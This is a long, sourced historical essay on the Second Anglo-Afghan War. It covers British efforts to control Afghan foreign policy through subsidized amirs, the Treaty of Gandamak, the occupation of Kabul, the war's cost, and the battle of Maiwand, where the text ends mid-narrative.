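# The Second Anglo-Afghan War and British control of Afghan foreign policy through a subsidized amir

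## Afghanistan, British India and Russia before the war

British India fought the rulers of Afghanistan in the Second Anglo-Afghan War from November 1878 to September 1880. British troops occupied Kabul and Kandahar, suffered one bad defeat in the field, won the last battle, and had left the country by the end of April 1881. They left Abdur Rahman in Kabul as the new amir, or ruler. He took British money and weapons, agreed to deal politically with other states only on British advice, and governed his own country as he pleased. The arrangement outlived him and lasted until 1919.

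Little in that bargain was new. British officials had paid amirs before, and had argued for more than twenty years over whether to station their own men in Afghanistan.

### Between two empires

Afghanistan had Persia to its west, British India to its south and east, and the Muslim states of Central Asia, which Russia was conquering, to its north. The British had only recently carried the border of India across the Indus to the foot of the mountains, by annexing Sind in 1843 and the Punjab in 1849. General Sir John Adye, a critic of British expansion writing in the 1890s, describes in *Indian Frontier Policy* the belt of hill country beyond that border, which ran some 1,200 miles from Kashmir to the sea near Karachi. Along the Afghan stretch, most of the tribes obeyed neither the British nor the amir. The two passes that mattered most to soldiers were the Khyber, on the road from Peshawar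 to Kabul, and the Bolan, further south on the road to Quetta and Kandahar.

Russian troops advanced faster and farther. In 1847 and 1848 they built three forts in the steppe north of the Central Asian states. Russia took Tashkent in 1865, made the ruler of Bukhara a vassal of the tsar in 1868, defeated Khiva in 1873 and annexed Kokand in 1876. Bukhara lay just across the river Oxus from the amir's northern provinces.

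British strategists wanted Afghanistan as a buffer state, a weaker country that the British and Russian empires would both keep out of so that they did not share a border. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Relations* traces the British attachment to Kabul back to the Mughal emperors, the first of whom, Babur, used the city as his base for invading India in 1526.

A Russian march on Delhi was nonetheless very unlikely. Adye pointed out that the few northern passes through the Hindu Kush were 12,000 to 18,000 feet high and open for only a few months a year, and that Russian garrisons were scattered over a near-desert. Russian officials had reached the same view. The historian Alexander Morrison, who has worked through the Russian archives, reports in *Beyond the ‘Great Game’* (2017) that the governor of Orenburg told a meeting in St Petersburg in April 1878 that an attack on India would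 need at least 150,000 men, whose supplies nobody could transport.

The more careful British officials worried about the effect of Russian influence inside India, where a small number of Europeans governed a vast population and a great rebellion had nearly overturned them in 1857. Lord Lytton became Viceroy in 1876. He headed the Government of India, the British administration that answered to the cabinet in London through the Secretary of State for India. He feared the unrest that Russians close to the frontier might stir up, and wrote that year that he was not guarding against "a wild Russian invasion of India". Russian officers also saw this weakness, and one of them, General Geins, called the British position in India hopeless. Russian planners inferred that the British would not dare to invade Afghanistan for fear of a Muslim rising in India, but Lytton concluded that he had to act first.

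### How an amir held power

An amir's most dangerous enemies were usually his relatives. There was no settled rule of succession, and his sons commonly governed provinces, which gave them revenue and soldiers to fight for the throne when he died. The amir had some regular regiments, but he also relied on levies that tribal chiefs brought to him and could take elsewhere. Much of his land tax was paid in grain, which left him short of the coin he needed to pay people to keep the peace. He paid allowances even to the Khyber tribes, over whom Kabul had little authority.

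Dost Mohammad had more or less united Afghanistan and had named his son Sher Ali heir. *Anglo-Afghan Relations, 1798–1878* (Munawwar Khan, 1950) describes the struggle for the throne after Dost Mohammad died in 1863. Two of Sher Ali's elder half-brothers, Afzal and Azim, rebelled in 1864 and lost. Two full brothers rebelled the next year and also lost, in a battle that killed Sher Ali's own heir. Then Afzal's son, Abdur Rahman, returned from across the Oxus with help from Bukhara and took Kabul in 1866, and Afzal became amir. Afzal died in 1867, and his successor, Azim, was so unpopular that Sher Ali was able to fight his way back to power in 1868. Sher Ali beat the last rebel army in January 1869, and Abdur Rahman ended up in Samarkand on a Russian pension.

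Through all this the Government of India recognised whoever held Kabul and helped nobody, which Sher Ali resented. The episode also shows that a sum that was small in the Indian budget could decide whether an amir's regiments were paid, so outsiders could hope to influence him cheaply. They could also use a rival in exile. In 1878 Geins proposed that if Sher Ali refused to receive a Russian envoy, the Russians should give Abdur Rahman a large sum and send him over the border to make trouble.

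### Two answers to one problem

Britain had broadly two ways to keep Russia out of Kabul, occupation and indirect influence. Occupation meant holding Afghan territory with British troops and officials. Indirect influence meant using money, arms, guarantees or threats to get the amir to act as the British wished while he went on governing. It can be hard to tell a ruler under influence from a ruler in name only. Zarena Aslami, in *The Second Anglo-Afghan War, or The Return of the Uninvited*, asks what sovereignty can mean where the British granted authority to rulers who then depended on them for subsidies and weapons.

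Everyone in the debate had in mind the events of 1839 to 1842, when the British occupied Kabul to replace Dost Mohammad with a ruler of their choosing. The occupation ended with their garrison destroyed on its retreat and Dost Mohammad back on his throne.

The forward policy was the view that India should be defended by agents, garrisons or frontiers pushed into or beyond Afghanistan. John Jacob, who was running Sind in 1856, gave it an early and fairly modest form. He wanted a British force at Quetta, above the Bolan Pass, where it could block that road and threaten the flank of any army using the Khyber. He also wanted a good road, and eventually a railway, behind it. From that position, he thought, the British could subsidise the Afghans until they saw their interests and Britain's as identical. He insisted that his plan had nothing in common with the invasion of 1839, which he called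 a crime.

Henry Durand, a veteran of that invasion, answered that Afghans would draw no such distinction and would see any British force above the passes as a permanent occupation. Lord Canning, the Governor-General, imagined 5,000 men 200 miles from their supplies, competing with the local people for scarce food. He added that a long military occupation brings civil government with it, "and civil government is sovereignty". According to Khan, the real disagreement was over whether Afghans could come to regard British troops nearby as allies, whatever the British said about their purpose.

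The opposing view became known as "masterly inactivity" in the 1860s, from the essays of J. W. S. Wyllie, a young official in British India. Its chief figure was John Lawrence, who governed the Punjab and was Viceroy from 1864 to 1869. Lawrence held that if the British left Afghanistan alone, a Russian army would come out of the passes exhausted, short of artillery and far from its base, and would meet fresh British troops in the plain. He argued that a British army sent forward to Kandahar would have to reoccupy the country, at a cost that would bankrupt India.

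Khan warns against treating these as two fixed parties, and the evidence is on his side. Herbert Edwardes, a Punjab official, leaned towards holding the Bolan in April 1858 and later that year dismissed the occupation of Quetta as part of "a vast pile of impracticable schemes"[...]

Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General until 1856, did not fear a Russian attack, but he thought Afghanistan worth some expense as a barrier. People did not divide along the same lines over money. Jacob wanted both a garrison and subsidies, while Lawrence at first opposed both. Jacob's central proposal had come about anyway by 1876, when the ruler of neighbouring Kalat accepted a British agent and troops at Quetta.

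### Paying amirs before 1878

Dalhousie's 1855 treaty with Dost Mohammad bound the amir to be the friend of Britain's friends and the enemy of its enemies. It placed no matching duty on the British and involved no money.

In the treaty of January 1857, the Government of India promised Dost Mohammad a lakh of rupees (100,000, then worth £10,000) a month for as long as Britain was at war with Persia. Persia had seized Herat, the city that commanded the western approach to Afghanistan. Lawrence negotiated the terms on orders, having complained that the British would get nothing from the amir "except by paying through the nose". British officers could enter the country to see how the amir spent the money, but those who went to Kandahar learned little about this. Once the payments stopped, only an Indian agent, "not a European officer", was to represent Britain at Kabul.

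Peace with Persia came within weeks, but rebellion broke out in India that spring, and the Government of India kept paying Dost Mohammad until September 1858. Khan puts the total at £260,000. Dost Mohammad's advisers pressed him to retake Peshawar while the British were weak, but he did not attack. Khan thinks the money helped restrain him, though he also distrusted the ruler of Bukhara, who was urging him to fight. In 1862, years after the payments ended, he attacked Herat against British wishes. The Government of India withdrew its agent from Kabul, but Dost Mohammad still took Herat.

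Sher Ali got a looser arrangement at Ambala in 1869, where the Viceroy, Lord Mayo, promised him money and occasional gifts of arms and agreed to send no British officers across the frontier. After five years of family war, Sher Ali most wanted a pledge to support his line of succession, but Mayo would not give it. The Russian foreign minister, Prince Gorchakov, wrote in 1873 that British influence over Sher Ali rested partly on subsidies, and he treated that influence as a guarantee of peace. Sher Ali seems to have seen it as a threat. According to a Russian envoy, he talked at length in 1878 about the danger to any independent government of accepting British subsidies.

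### The crisis of 1876–78

The pressure on Sher Ali began in London in 1875, when the Conservative government told the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, to obtain the amir's consent to British agents at Herat and Kandahar. Northbrook replied that the Afghan chiefs would object and that Sher Ali was too insecure to overrule them. The cabinet repeated its demand in November. Northbrook objected again in January 1876, and Lytton replaced him that year.

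Lytton wanted a permanent British mission at Kabul. He argued that small states gravitate to large ones, and that Afghanistan would move towards Russia if it did not move towards Britain. The promise in the 1857 treaty stood in his way, so he maintained that it had lapsed with the rest of the treaty. Khan rejects this reading. Sher Ali sent a minister to Peshawar for talks that ran into 1877. The minister said he had no power to conclude a treaty, and he died a few weeks later. The amir offered another envoy, but Lytton had decided that the amir was stalling. Morrison judges that Lytton was by then looking for an excuse to impose a mission, by force if necessary.

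Russia had just beaten the Ottoman Empire, and Britain was threatening to take away Russia's gains. At a meeting in St Petersburg in April 1878, the war minister, Dmitri Miliutin, rejected an invasion of India and chose the cheaper option of marching columns of troops towards the Afghan frontier to frighten the British. He also suggested sending an envoy to assure the amir that the troops meant him no harm. Morrison describes the decision to send an envoy, the most consequential of the meeting, as almost an afterthought.

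About 12,000 Russian troops gathered at Jam and other places around Samarkand, where many fell sick, and went no further. The Congress of Berlin settled the European dispute in July, and on 30 July the order to stand down reached General von Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan. His envoy, General Stolietov, was already inside Afghanistan and kept going. The threat that Lytton feared became more concrete afterwards. Oleg Alpeev (2023) finds in *Behind the Scenes of the Jam Expedition* that the failure at Jam led Russian commanders to begin regular planning for a war with Britain in Central Asia, with an offensive towards Herat.

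Stolietov entered Kabul on 10 August to gun salutes and cheering crowds. Accounts differ on how welcome he was. Frederick Roberts, a general who commanded in the war that followed, writes in his memoir *Forty-One Years in India* that the amir's council had apparently chosen Russia over England. But in June the Government of India's newswriter at Kabul had reported that Sher Ali was trying to keep the mission out. The amir expected to lose his kingdom to the British if he sided with Russia and Russia failed, and to be ruined if he rejected the Russians. The newswriter's report deserves more weight because it was written before the outcome was known and a British informant had little reason to invent the reluctance. Once Stolietov arrived, however, Sher Ali drafted an agreement with him for Russian protection.

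Lytton was furious but also pleased. On 3 August, relying on early and partly mistaken reports, he wrote to Lord Cranbrook, the Secretary of State for India, that the Russian move "fortunately affords us a convenient opportunity". Since the amir had received a Russian envoy, he could hardly claim to be unable to receive a British one. On 14 August Lytton wrote to Sher Ali to announce a mission under General Sir Neville Chamberlain. News of the mission reached Kabul on 17 August, the day the amir's favourite son and heir died, and Lytton received no answer.

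Chamberlain left Peshawar on 21 September without one. He halted short of the Khyber and sent Major Louis Cavagnari, a frontier political officer, ahead with a few horsemen to ask for passage. Near the fort of Ali Masjid, the Afghan commander, Faiz Muhammad, politely told Cavagnari that he had orders to stop the mission and that only their friendship had kept him from opening fire. The Russian officer whom Stolietov had left at Kabul had advised the amir, Sher Ali, to play for time. He also reported that the Russians' presence had emboldened the amir to resist.

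In his reply to Lytton, dated 6 October, the amir complained of receiving threatening letters while in mourning and offered no apology. Lytton proposed to advance at once, but Cranbrook held him back and insisted on a last letter demanding an apology and the acceptance of a permanent British mission. Lytton sent this ultimatum on 30 October, with a deadline of 20 November. The British wrote the demand for a permanent mission into the Treaty of Gandamak the next year.

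On the day the ultimatum went out, Miliutin telegraphed von Kaufman to urge Sher Ali to come to terms with Britain. Nine days later Miliutin ruled out even covert military help. Sher Ali had provoked Britain partly because he was relying on Russia's friendship, but Russia gave him only advice. Lytton had received no acceptance by the 20th.

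## Invasion, the Treaty of Gandamak and the occupation of Kabul, 1878–80

British troops crossed the frontier on 21 November 1878, the day after Lytton's deadline ran out. Sher Ali's reply, dated the 19th, did not reach the Viceroy until the 30th and contained no apology. About 40,000 men, most of them Indian soldiers, advanced in three columns through the Khyber Pass, the Kurram valley and the Bolan Pass.

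The Khyber column first attacked Ali Masjid, where Faiz Muhammad had turned Cavagnari back two months earlier. The garrison held out for a day and withdrew overnight, and the column moved on to Jalalabad. In the Kurram valley, Roberts found an Afghan force holding the Peiwar Kotal, a steep pass on the way to Kabul. The National Army Museum's *Second Afghan War* puts that force at 18,000 men with 11 guns, though figures for Afghan numbers in this war are rough and come mostly from the British side. Roberts feigned a frontal attack, led Gurkhas and other troops round the flank by night, and on 2 December drove the Afghans off and took all their guns. The third column marched through the Bolan Pass and occupied Kandahar in January.

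By the end of that month, the British held a great part of Afghanistan, according to the official narrative in Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads relating to India* (1933). None of the columns had gone on to Kabul, which the amir had already left.

Sher Ali had gone north in December with the last of the Russian mission, leaving as regent his son Yaqub Khan, whom he had kept in prison for years. He seems to have hoped that the British would overstretch themselves and that the tribes would rise, as they had in 1841, and he still expected Russian help. Toriya's *Afghanistan as a Buffer State between Regional Powers* prints the letter of 2 January 1879 in which Von Kaufman ended his hope of Russian help. Von Kaufman wrote that the tsar had ordered him to say that Russia could not send troops "now". As consolation, he added that British ministers had promised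 the Russian ambassador in London not to injure Afghan independence, and he wrote of the amir's own fortunes, "It all depends on the decree of God."

The amir's hold on the north was also failing. He had freed several local rulers from prison in return for promises to fight the British, but some went home and declared independence. Sher Ali died at Mazar-i-Sharif on 21 February.

### The Treaty of Gandamak

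Yaqub became amir and opened negotiations. He went to the British camp at Gandamak, about 70 miles east of Kabul, and signed a treaty with Cavagnari on 26 May 1879. Lytton ratified it four days later.

The Treaty of Gandamak had ten articles. The first declared perpetual peace, and in the second the amir promised an amnesty for Afghans who had dealt with the British during the war. The third contained the main political bargain. In the text held by the Qatar Digital Library, the amir agreed to conduct his foreign relations "in accordance with the advice and wishes of the British Government". He could not make agreements with foreign states or fight them without British consent. In return, the British would support him against foreign aggression with money, arms or troops, used as they thought best. Dalhousie's treaty of 1855 had not obliged them to give such support.

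Article 4 gave Lytton the permanent mission he had gone to war for. A British representative would live at Kabul with an escort, and the British could send agents to the Afghan frontiers whenever they thought an important event abroad required it. The amir could keep his own agent at the Viceroy's court. Under Article 5, also in the Qatar Digital Library text, the amir guaranteed the safety of British agents and the British promised that those agents "shall never in any way interfere with the internal administration" of his country, but both commitments were under strain within weeks.

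The next three articles dealt with trade, roads and a telegraph line from Kurram to Kabul, which the British would build and the amir would protect. In Article 9 the British handed back Kandahar and Jalalabad but kept control of the Khyber and Michni passes and of relations with the tribes around them. They also kept the districts of Kurram, Pishin and Sibi. Fuoli (2017), in *Colonialism and state-building in Afghanistan*, writes that the treaty permanently severed these districts from Afghanistan. But the treaty text in the Qatar Digital Library calls them "assigned districts", not permanently severed, and grants the amir any revenue left after the costs of administration. Fuoli's description better fits the practical effect, since Britain never gave back Pishin or Sibi.

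Under Article 10, the British promised the amir and his successors six lakhs of rupees a year (nominally £60,000), half the rate they had paid Dost Mohammad in 1857. The subsidy was in return for "the efficient fulfilment in their entirety" of all the other articles. On a strict reading, the Government of India could therefore stop the money over any breach, from a badly guarded road to a treaty with Russia.

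Lytton told Cranbrook that the treaty gave Britain a paramount position in Afghanistan that no earlier British government had achieved. Historians have broadly agreed with him about its terms, and Encyclopaedia Iranica quotes D. P. Singhal's judgement that it made the amir "virtually a feudatory of the British Crown". It was less clear whether an amir in Yaqub's position could deliver what he had signed.

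### Six weeks of a British resident

Cavagnari, by now Sir Louis, reached Kabul on 24 July 1879. He was to be a resident, a British officer stationed at a ruler's court to report and to advise or direct. The British had managed Indian princes through residents since early in the century, and the line between advising a prince and directing him had always been vague.

Lytton's instructions to Cavagnari, which Fuoli quotes from the private correspondence, were vague in this way. He said that the resident's presence stood for British support of the amir's authority and did not mean foreign supervision of every detail of Afghan government. But he also said that if Yaqub showed any tendency to swagger or shirk, he should be "pulled up sharp and made to mend his paces". Lytton compared the alliance to that of a man and a horse, in which the question of who was master had to be settled.

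Cavagnari leaned towards the second instruction. He thought the amir's administration corrupt, cultivated the amir's counsellors, pressed for reforms and asked Lytton for more freedom to intervene. He also proposed that he and Yaqub tour the frontiers at Herat and in the north. In August the amir's ministers assured him that they would consider British wishes when choosing provincial governors. Fuoli takes this as a sign that the residency was on its way to real influence, but the evidence is thin. The ministers had good reason to be agreeable to Cavagnari, who had an army behind him, and they did not have to act on the assurance until a post fell vacant.

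Yaqub was losing control of his country. Several provinces were trying to stop sending him revenue, and he could not pay his soldiers. Regiments in Herat had already rioted over their pay, and his brother Ayub Khan, the city's governor, had sent them to Kabul after assuring them that Yaqub would pay them. On 3 September they mutinied. They went to the residency to demand the money from the British, and Cavagnari refused. The soldiers, joined by a crowd from the city, stormed and burned the buildings and killed Cavagnari and nearly everyone with him, about 200 people by the National Army Museum's count. The Kizilbash, a Shia community in Kabul, offered men to relieve the residency, but Yaqub sent no effective help.

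The British had waged a campaign to place one officer and his escort in Kabul. Under Article 5 of the Treaty of Gandamak, their safety depended on the amir, whose own troops would not obey him.

### Governing Kabul

The Government of India recalled Roberts from leave and sent him up the Kurram route with a new force. The amir, Yaqub, rode out to join him and was in the British camp while Afghans were still fighting the British advance. Roberts beat them at Charasiab, just south of the capital, on 6 October and took Kabul within days.

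Alfred Lyall, the Government of India's foreign secretary, ordered Roberts to "assume and exercise supreme administrative authority", to disarm the city, and to keep the amir, Yaqub, safe "with due control over his movements". Punishment was to be "speedy and impressive without being indiscriminate or prolonged". On 11 October Roberts proclaimed that the people who had resisted him were rebels against the amir, who was by then effectively his prisoner. Yaqub abdicated that month, ending this pretence. In December the British moved him to India, where he lived until 1923.

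Roberts put up a gallows in the ruins of the residency. A Commission of Enquiry searched for those who had taken part in the attack, and Kizilbash and Hazaras, both largely Shia peoples, helped identify suspects. Roberts had the men it convicted hanged. According to Fuoli, who unusually studies the occupation as a government as well as a campaign, the commission soon began to try ordinary criminal cases and became in effect the city's court.

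Roberts told Lyall in October that he would govern without "any Afghan element", but he kept the junior officials of the old government in their posts because he had nobody else who could do the work. He made Major-General Hills military governor of Kabul and the country for ten miles around. Ghulam Hassan Khan, a frontier chief in British service, assisted Hills. Roberts took over the state treasury and tax collection, and by November he had replaced the Indian soldiers guarding the streets with local watchmen, many of them probably from the old Afghan army. He also held durbars, formal audiences at which chiefs submitted to him and received robes of honour, as they would have before an amir.

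Revenue mattered most because the troops around Kabul needed food for the winter. Under earlier amirs, local chiefs and governors had collected the tax, kept a large part of it as allowances and sent on the rest. Roberts appointed new governors in the nearby districts of Kohistan, Maidan and Logar and sent them out with cash. Each district now owed a fixed quantity of fodder and other supplies, and one influential man received an advance of money and was responsible for all of it. Roberts expected this to be less trouble than sending out his own foraging parties.

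Fuoli suggests that the new system helped to cause the rising that followed, because it took resources away from men who had been living on them. This is plausible, but she offers it as a hypothesis and concedes that no detailed record shows whether Roberts left the old allowances in place. The occupying army was also hanging people and requisitioning fodder as winter approached, and it would have had enemies however taxes were collected.

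She argues more broadly that the British were building an "embryonic colony" at Kabul, with police, courts and land revenue on the Indian pattern, and that they meant it to last. The British did create these institutions, but it is harder to establish that they intended them to be permanent. Lyall wrote of the possibility of "being forced" into closer control than the government had "contemplated or desired", which seems to describe a reluctant commitment more than a planned one. Lytton did want garrisons to stay, and by the end of the year he had adopted a plan to break Afghanistan into separate states. But much of what Roberts did can be explained by the needs of the next few months, because an army that stays in a city and buys its food there has to police it and decide who collects the taxes.

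Roberts's authority weakened quickly with distance from Kabul. He tried to reach Herat and the north through Afghan intermediaries, since Lyall had warned him that anyone he sent to the north would have no British troops or money. The chiefs of Badakhshan, in the far north-east, did offer their allegiance, in the hope of protection from Kabul. Herat ignored him. At Ghazni, 90 miles to the south-west, the governor told his neighbours that the amir was back in full authority and that Roberts had announced that he and his army were only "guests of four days". Roberts repeatedly tried and failed to replace the governor.

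### The rising of December 1879

Ghazni became the centre of resistance. An elderly religious leader, Mushk-i Alam, called for holy war, and the insurgents proclaimed Yaqub's young son Musa Jan amir. In December several Afghan forces converged on Kabul. Roberts could not hold the city and withdrew his 7,000 men into the walled cantonment of Sherpur, just to the north.

Roberts had stocked Sherpur with supplies, which probably spared him a retreat like that of 1842. The Afghans attacked before dawn on 23 December. The National Army Museum puts their number at about 50,000, while other accounts mention forces as small as 10,000. The defenders' fire broke the assault, and by the next morning the attackers had scattered. Roberts then reoccupied Kabul. Elsewhere, insurgents had attacked the British-appointed governors of Jalalabad, Khost and Kurram.

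Roberts then gave up trying to rule without an Afghan partner. In January 1880 he ended martial law, abolished Hills's post and put the city and its district under Wali Muhammad Khan, a half-brother of Sher Ali who had helped the British since before the war. Roberts's proclamation promised the people government according to their own customs and stated that Wali Muhammad would act "subject to my general supervision and control". Roberts still chose the district governors and controlled the land revenue, and he admitted that it was hard to say where his powers ended and Wali Muhammad's began. The change brought little relief, as opposition from Ghazni continued all year and the British never extended their control far beyond the districts around Kabul.

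In the south, British officers had run Kandahar directly since January 1879 and were preparing to hand it back to the amir's governor when Cavagnari died. The Government of India then stopped the withdrawal. Early in 1880 it ordered General Donald Stewart, who commanded there, to march his division to Kabul while troops from Bombay took over the garrison. On 19 April, at Ahmad Khel near Ghazni, a mass of Afghan swordsmen charged his column and nearly broke it before rifle and artillery fire drove them back. Stewart reached Kabul in May.

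This left the British with two field armies at the capital and no Afghan government to take over when they withdrew. Since the spring they had been negotiating with Abdur Rahman, who had returned from exile in Samarkand, and in July they recognised him as amir of Kabul. Five days later, the troops who had replaced Stewart's in the south were heavily defeated at Maiwand.

Fuoli finds that the British had relied heavily on Hazaras and Kizilbash as guides, investigators and envoys, and that the position of these Shia communities worsened after the troops withdrew. She argues that Abdur Rahman's later treatment of the Hazaras was partly a result of their continuing ties with British India.

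### The dead

The usual totals for British and Indian deaths over the whole war, including Maiwand and Kandahar, are roughly 1,850 in action or from wounds and at least 8,000 from disease. Total Afghan losses are unknown, but more than 5,000 Afghans probably died in the major battles alone.

Even the British figures are unreliable. FIBIwiki's *Annex 2*, the introduction to a list of the dead compiled from medal rolls and burial registers, shows that the official lists omit many deaths. The medal roll for one battalion of the Northumberland Fusiliers records three deaths but omits 50 to 60 men who died of cholera. Another regiment's roll has more than a thousand names and records no deaths. The published casualty list for the 92nd Highlanders at the battle of Kandahar counts only those who died within three or four days. Because of these omissions, the true number of dead was higher than any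 official return. *Annex 2* names the cholera epidemic of spring and early summer 1879, at the end of the first campaign, as the worst single episode. The 17th (Leicestershire) Regiment served only in that campaign and still lost more men than most regiments in the war.

### The bill

In February 1880 the Government of India reported that the war had cost £676,381 in its first financial year, according to the financial statement in the Parliament Digital Library. Officials had forecast £670,000. They expected the whole war, up to the spring of 1881, to cost just under £6 million.

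That spring the treasuries in India began to run short of cash. The Liberals had meanwhile won the British general election, Lytton had resigned, and the new Secretary of State for India, Lord Hartington, had to explain the situation to the House of Commons on 17 August. His figures, recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, exclude the railways that the government was building towards the frontier.

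| Financial year | Estimate of February 1880 | Added by August 1880 | Revised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1878–79 | £676,000 | £2,300,000 | £2,976,000 |
| 1879–80 | £3,216,000 | £3,200,000 | £6,416,000 |
| 1880–81 | £2,090,000 | £3,500,000 | £5,590,000 |
| Total | £5,982,000 | £9,000,000 | £14,982,000 |

Most of the missing money had already been spent, but the military accounts included spending only after clerks had audited it, usually about three months late. In peacetime the delay did no harm, because spending changed little from quarter to quarter. In wartime spending rose, the audit fell further behind, and officials based each new estimate only on the earlier spending that had been recorded. The civil treasuries had exact records of the cash they had given the army. Over two years it came to £4.2 million more than the recorded military spending, but nobody had compared the two sets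 of figures.

The Government of India at first blamed rising prices and transport costs, then withdrew the explanation and admitted that it had been looking in the wrong place. In July 1880 The Spectator's *The Bill for the Afghan War* compared the government to a millionaire who suspects his agents of overspending but never opens his bank-book. The magazine had opposed the war from the start, and Hartington belonged to the party that had condemned it. But the essential facts come from Lytton's own finance minister, Sir John Strachey, who conceded that his government had not known the war's current cost. Hartington cleared Lytton's ministers of hiding the figures to win an election, but accused them of habitually underrating every difficulty of the war from the beginning. When the ministers drew up their estimates in February 1880, at least 60,000 men were in Afghanistan or on the roads leading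 to it, officers were paying tribes along the route to leave the convoys alone, and Stewart already had his orders to march.

The bill kept growing. In March 1881 Hartington gave the Commons a new total, recorded in Hansard, of £15.5 million for military operations and £4.1 million for frontier railways. By August The Spectator was reporting £23.4 million for the two together. Most of the difference comes from exchange rates. Hartington converted 2,349 lakhs of rupees at 1s. 8d. to the rupee. At the old book rate of two shillings, the same amount comes to £23.5 million.

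Britain paid £5 million of the £23.4 million total. According to Hansard's *The Annual Financial Statement*, the Treasury wrote off a £2 million loan to India and paid the remainder at £500,000 a year. Hartington defended the grant as just because the cabinet in London had pressed the policy on the Indian government against its advice. Indian taxpayers paid the other £18.4 million. About £4 million of that came from money the Government of India had set aside, partly from new taxes, as insurance against famine.

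## The defeat at Maiwand and Roberts' march to Kandahar

Ayub Khan, Yaqub's brother, had held Herat throughout the occupation. In June 1880, while the British were still negotiating with Abdur Rahman, he marched towards Kandahar with infantry, cavalry and about thirty guns.

The settlement taking shape at Kabul offered Ayub nothing. Kakar (1968), in *The Consolidation of the Central Authority in Afghanistan under Amir 'Abd al-Rahman*, describes Lytton's refusal to accept him as amir. Lepel Griffin, who was handling the talks at Kabul, suggested Ayub in June as a substitute for Abdur Rahman, but the new Viceroy, Lord Ripon, saw no good reason to change candidates. Ayub did have Afghan supporters among the resistance leaders around Ghazni, who wanted one of Sher Ali's family on the throne and rejected any division of the country.

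Accounts differ on how much Ayub hoped to win. According to the official narrative in Qatar Digital Library, he wanted to add Kandahar to his principality of Herat. Miskimon, writing for Warfare History Network, thinks Ayub meant to unseat Abdur Rahman and take the throne at Kabul. Some evidence supports Miskimon's view. In March, Abdur Rahman's mother told General Stewart that Ayub had invited her son to join him in a march on Kabul and that her son had refused, although she had an obvious interest in presenting her son as Britain's friend. Ayub's decision to besiege Kandahar after his victory is consistent with either aim, since he could hardly have gone on to Kabul with a British garrison behind him.

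### A brigade without its ally

Earlier in 1880 the British had made Sher Ali Khan, a namesake of the dead amir, Wali (ruler) of a separate Kandahar. The Wali's army was at Girishk, on the river Helmand, between Ayub and the city. Colonel St John, the British political officer at Kandahar, told General James Primrose, the commander there, on 27 June that Ayub had left Herat, and urged him to support the Wali. Primrose recommended sending a brigade of infantry, a cavalry regiment and a battery of horse artillery.

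The Government of India approved the advance on 1 July but forbade the brigade to cross the Helmand. It also ordered more troops to Kandahar, because the Commander-in-Chief in India thought the remaining garrison too weak. Primrose knew these reinforcements would take some time to arrive, but he sent Brigadier-General George Burrows off on 3 July, fearing that Ayub's approach would unsettle Kandahar. He explained his reasons in a despatch published that November in The London Gazette.

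A brigade of that size could have reinforced the Wali's army but could not adequately replace it. In mid-July the Wali's troops mutinied. FIBIS's *Battle of Maiwand* puts the local force that the British had counted on at 6,000 men, more than twice Burrows's strength. Burrows chased the mutineers, scattered them and recovered their guns, but they had carried off or destroyed the little food on the far bank of the river. He fell back to Khushk-i-Nakhud, where he could feed his men and horses. In his report in The London Gazette, he wrote that he had expected a friendly country and a loyal army, but the Wali was a refugee in his camp and "every man's hand was against us".

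The brigade had lost its original purpose, but the Government of India gave it a new one because it feared that Ayub would bypass Kandahar and reach Ghazni, where he could join the resistance that had besieged Roberts the previous winter. On 21 July the Commander-in-Chief telegraphed that Ayub must not slip past without a fight. The next day's telegram, also in The London Gazette, gave Primrose "full liberty to attack Ayub" if he thought himself strong enough. The telegrams left the decision to the officers on the spot but made clear that the government badly wanted a battle. These officers knew very little about Ayub's strength, because Burrows had no reliable spies and depended on what his cavalry patrols could see.

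### The battle of 27 July

On 26 July Burrows learned that 2,000 of Ayub's horsemen and many ghazis, irregular fighters who had joined for a holy war, had reached the Maiwand area, and that the main army would follow at once. He decided to move there too, and set out at about half past six the next morning with all his stores and baggage, because he had no men to spare to guard them if he left them behind. After about eight miles he saw large bodies of troops from Ayub's main army, which had arrived before him, crossing his front.

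Burrows had 2,476 men and twelve guns. Six of the guns were the Wali's old smooth-bores, manned by improvised gunners from the 66th Foot. His infantry consisted of one British regiment, the 66th, and two Bombay regiments, the 1st Grenadiers and the 30th (Jacob's Rifles). Many of the Bombay men were recent recruits.

Estimates of Ayub's army vary much more. Burrows reported 25,000 men in The London Gazette, but he based this on the area the army covered, seen through haze and dust, and his defeat gave him a reason to exaggerate. Military History Matters' *The Battle of Maiwand* gives the Afghans an advantage of about seven to one over the British, which would mean nearly 19,000 men. FIBIS lists 9,000 infantry and 3,000 cavalry. The ghazis, whom nobody could count reliably, may account for some of the difference. Estimates of the artillery are closer, at thirty to thirty-six guns. Even on the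 lowest figures, the Afghans had nearly five men to each of Burrows's and more than twice his guns.

The British reached a village with a wide ravine in front of it. Brigadier-General Nuttall, who led the cavalry, had stopped there to study the enemy when Lieutenant Hector Maclaine took two guns across the ravine and hurried towards the Afghans. Nuttall sent riders to recall him, but Maclaine opened fire before they reached him. Nuttall then crossed with more guns and cavalry to support him, and the infantry followed. Nuttall called Maclaine's advance unauthorised, but Burrows wrote of two guns and a troop of cavalry covering the infantry as it deployed, as though this had been part of his plan. This makes it hard to blame Maclaine alone for the choice of battlefield.

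Burrows formed his infantry in a line, with guns in the centre and cavalry on the left. He recorded the first shots at a quarter to twelve, nearly an hour later than Nuttall did. The Afghan guns replied after about half an hour and gradually spread along the British front. The infantry could lie down, but Nuttall found no cover on the plain for the horses, which stood under fire from five batteries for about three hours. The shelling killed or wounded 149 of them, according to his report in The London Gazette. Meanwhile the Afghans used dry watercourses and folds in the ground to get closer, and their cavalry worked round the British left towards the baggage.

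Some British officers thought the Afghan gunnery so accurate that Russians must have directed it. The website Maiwand Day reports that no evidence for this has appeared in Afghanistan, Britain or Russia in the 130 years since. It also suggests that Burrows might have avoided defeat if the Afghans had not had the advantage in guns. The timing of the collapse fits that view. Around midday British volleys stopped an advance by Ayub's regular infantry, and Burrows still felt confident in the early afternoon. But by then his cavalry had been losing men and horses for hours, and his smooth-bore guns had to leave the line to fetch ammunition.

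Between two and three o'clock the Afghan guns slackened and the ghazis charged the centre. They captured Maclaine's two guns, which he had kept in place to fire one more round after being ordered to withdraw. The infantry then gave way, starting on the left, where most accounts place two companies of Jacob's Rifles that had been unsteady since the morning. Burrows wrote that the line "rolled up like a wave to the right". The men on the left fell back onto the troops beside them and broke up their formation, so the 66th, at the right end of the line, had to retreat in the middle of a crowd.

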